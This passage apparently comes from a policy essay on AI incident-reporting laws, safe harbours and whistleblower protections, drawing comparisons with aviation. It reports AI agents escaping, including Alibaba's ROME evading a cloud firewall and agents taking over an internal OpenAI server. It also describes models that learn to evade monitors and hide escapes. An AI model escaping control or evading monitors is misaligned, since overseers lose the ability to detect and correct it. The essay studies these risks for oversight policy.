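The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and technicians. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife that shows the value of several sources. It estimated that 91 per cent of collisions reached the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7 per cent. The study supports having many reporters but offers little evidence about immunity, because nobody expects to be punished for hitting an animal.

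A pilot's position also differs from an AI developer's. In a reader comment on the CircleID article, Justin Philip Flores points out that controllers and radar operators can see an aircraft without a report. In the formula, *q* is therefore high for a pilot in controlled airspace and low for a developer whose agent escapes on an internal network. Limited immunity is worth more to the pilot, who has more reason to expect to be caught.

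Flores gives the example of ROME, an agent built at Alibaba. A cloud firewall caught its escape, and the team at first took it for an ordinary security incident. They traced it to their own agent only after comparing the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The episode then appeared as an anecdote in a much longer research paper, which the press overlooked for months.

Aviation's waiver also protects individuals, whereas the AI proposals mostly protect companies. An AI waiver modelled more closely on aviation's would protect an engineer who admits dismissing an alert. Aviation has voluntary programmes but still requires notice of accidents and listed incidents, so an airline cannot report a crash only to NASA. An AI law could likewise keep its compulsory list and add a protected voluntary channel for everything else.

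Two proposals could supply that channel. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme and national database at NIST, the federal standards institute. Like NASA, NIST does not enforce laws, but it is part of the Department of Commerce, whose Secretary would enforce the AI Incident Reporting bill. The Linux Foundation has proposed SAFE, an industry exchange that participating organisations would run and governments could only observe. TinyFish notes that SAFE has neither an independent recipient nor a safe harbour for companies that disclose.

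### India's separation of reporting from penalty

In January 2025, an Indian government panel proposed a national database of AI incidents, coordinated by the information technology ministry. Its purpose was to learn how often AI risks cause real problems, not to punish those who reported them. SFIT Library (2025), which reposted an account of the proposal, lists privacy violations, system failures and "unexpected emergent behaviour" among the incidents it could cover. At first, only public bodies that use AI would be required to report.

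The final *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) are not a statute, so a private company faces no fine under them for failing to report an incident.

This removes one fear about reporting, but it also removes the financial reason to report. If *P* is zero, reporting always costs slightly more than staying silent, however well the law protects the notice. The approach makes more sense in India than in California. Schwab and colleagues observe that the most capable models come mainly from the United States and China, so an Indian database would receive reports mostly from organisations that use models, and fining hospitals or small firms for poor paperwork would achieve little. A state that hosts frontier developers could adopt India's emphasis on learning and still penalise failure to report.

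### Confidential notices and public lessons

The more strictly a law keeps notices confidential, the less other developers and the public may learn from them. If one company's agents escape through a flaw in a common type of server, a confidential notice doesn't help other companies that use the same type of server.

All three states will publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The California statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state's emergency office to give aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York and Illinois can add anything else their officials consider relevant to frontier model safety, so they could also explain causes and repairs.

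Aggregation works poorly with so few companies and such a high notification threshold. An engineer would learn nothing useful from hearing that California received two notices in a year. A single sentence such as "check whether agents can leave messages on the server that supplies their software packages" would be more useful without naming anyone.

Accascina proposes that reports stay confidential and lessons become public by default, with narrow, documented exceptions that expire and can be reviewed. The company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but would not alone decide whether publication was safe. NASA already does something similar by letting any pilot read its database and safety bulletins. GovAI also wants governments to ensure that lessons reach the whole industry.

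Officials should not wait until a January summary to warn developers about a flaw found the previous February. They could send every registered developer a short warning as soon as they understood the flaw, and publish the warning once the companies had fixed their systems.

### Safe harbours and negligence

"Safe harbour" can mean protection for a notice, relief from a fine, or immunity from liability for the harm itself. This last form is by far the most generous, and an Illinois bill shows its dangers.

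The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which is separate from SB 315, the bill that became law, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. If staff saw an alert like OpenAI's in June 2026, let the evaluation continue, and the agents then caused deaths that met the bill's definition of critical harm, a court might find the staff careless but not reckless. In that case, the families would have no claim. The developer would qualify for immunity through documents it published before the incident, without having to report anything afterwards.

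The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, is what would give a developer's other duties their force. That is persuasive, since a company that will pay for the harm has a reason to prevent it whether or not officials are watching. A safe harbour for reporting can leave that liability alone, as in this illustrative clause:

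> No court or agency may use a first notice as evidence against a developer that sent it on time and in good faith. This protection does not cover (a) records that exist apart from the notice; (b) an event the developer caused deliberately or recklessly; (c) an event that recurred after the developer knew its cause; or (d) a case about whether the developer reported truthfully and on time. The protection does not prevent officials from opening an investigation or acting to stop a danger.

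An injured person could still sue and demand the logs. The developer would only be protected from having its notice, written hurriedly within three days, used against it in court. Some developers will think this is too little protection, because officials could still use the notice to work out where to look.

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours before making them permanent, which is sensible because nobody knows how much protection it takes to change a developer's behaviour. A pilot could cover near misses for two years and then lapse unless the legislature renewed it. Officials could measure how long developers took to detect events, how often a fuller report contradicted the first notice, and how often an outsider found an incident before the developer reported it. The number of notices would be a poor measure, because developers might send more trivial ones.

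### Developers that do not look

A low notification threshold can make a careful developer look dangerous. Suppose two companies each have 100 escapes a year. One detects and reports 80, and the other detects and reports 20. Anyone who compares the totals will conclude that the first company is four times as dangerous, and its managers may become less willing to pay for good monitoring.

Matias and Zhang object that New York's law gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend strong standards for documenting and reducing conflicts of interest. A conflict arises, for example, when the manager who decides whether an event is reportable is also responsible for releasing the model on time.

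Training can make the problem worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model may learn either to follow the rule or to evade the monitor. Both reduce the number of alerts, but a model that learns to evade the monitor becomes more dangerous.

Officials can partly correct for this by comparing a developer's notices with incidents that other people find. Suppose outsiders independently discover 10 escapes at each company. The first company had already reported 8 of its 10, and the second only 2. Each company's total can then be estimated as

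notices sent ÷ share of outsiders' discoveries already reported.

This gives 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 for the first company and 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 for the second. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate is unreliable when the numbers are this small, and it will be too low if developers and outsiders tend to miss the same escapes, as they may when a model hides well. Even so, a company whose incidents outsiders keep discovering deserves closer attention than one that sends many notices.

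### Reports from employees and the public

Employees can reveal incidents that a company has found and kept quiet about. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that California protects any employee who tells the authorities that a developer has broken the law, including by failing to report a critical safety incident. Employees who work on the risk of such incidents can also report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

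Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and tell them each month what the company has done about their concern. But an employee who uses the channel in good faith is protected from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause for their belief.

The protections also exclude contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour, and outside evaluators. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a hundredth of the maximum for failing to report an incident. LawAI notes that an employee can also sue for damages and a court order, which may deter a large company more than the fine.

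California's high notification threshold also weakens the protection for employees. OpenAI had no duty to report its agents' takeover of an internal server in June 2026, so an employee could not have told the attorney general that the company was breaking the reporting rule. To be protected, the employee would have needed to work on incident risk and have reasonable cause to believe that the takeover showed a danger from a catastrophic risk. Removing the injury condition for loss-of-control incidents would protect many more employees without amending the whistleblower provisions.

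Illinois has similar rules and lets covered employees report directly to its emergency management agency as well as the attorney general. New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors. It also covers reports of dangers to public health or safety that break no law, and LawAI points out that significant harm to one person can be enough to qualify.

From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of reports from covered employees, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Legislators could compare it with the emergency office's summary of developers' reports. If employees reported six dangers in a year when developers reported none, legislators would have reason to ask whether the companies were concealing incidents or the law did not require them to report the dangers.

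Officials in all three states can ignore incident reports from the public, which protects a small office from thousands of minor complaints, such as those about rude chatbots. But when an agent has entered an organisation's systems, that organisation may hold the only evidence that the developer has not seen or has chosen not to disclose. Officials should have to review reports from these organisations and ask the developer for an explanation if it has not sent a matching notice.
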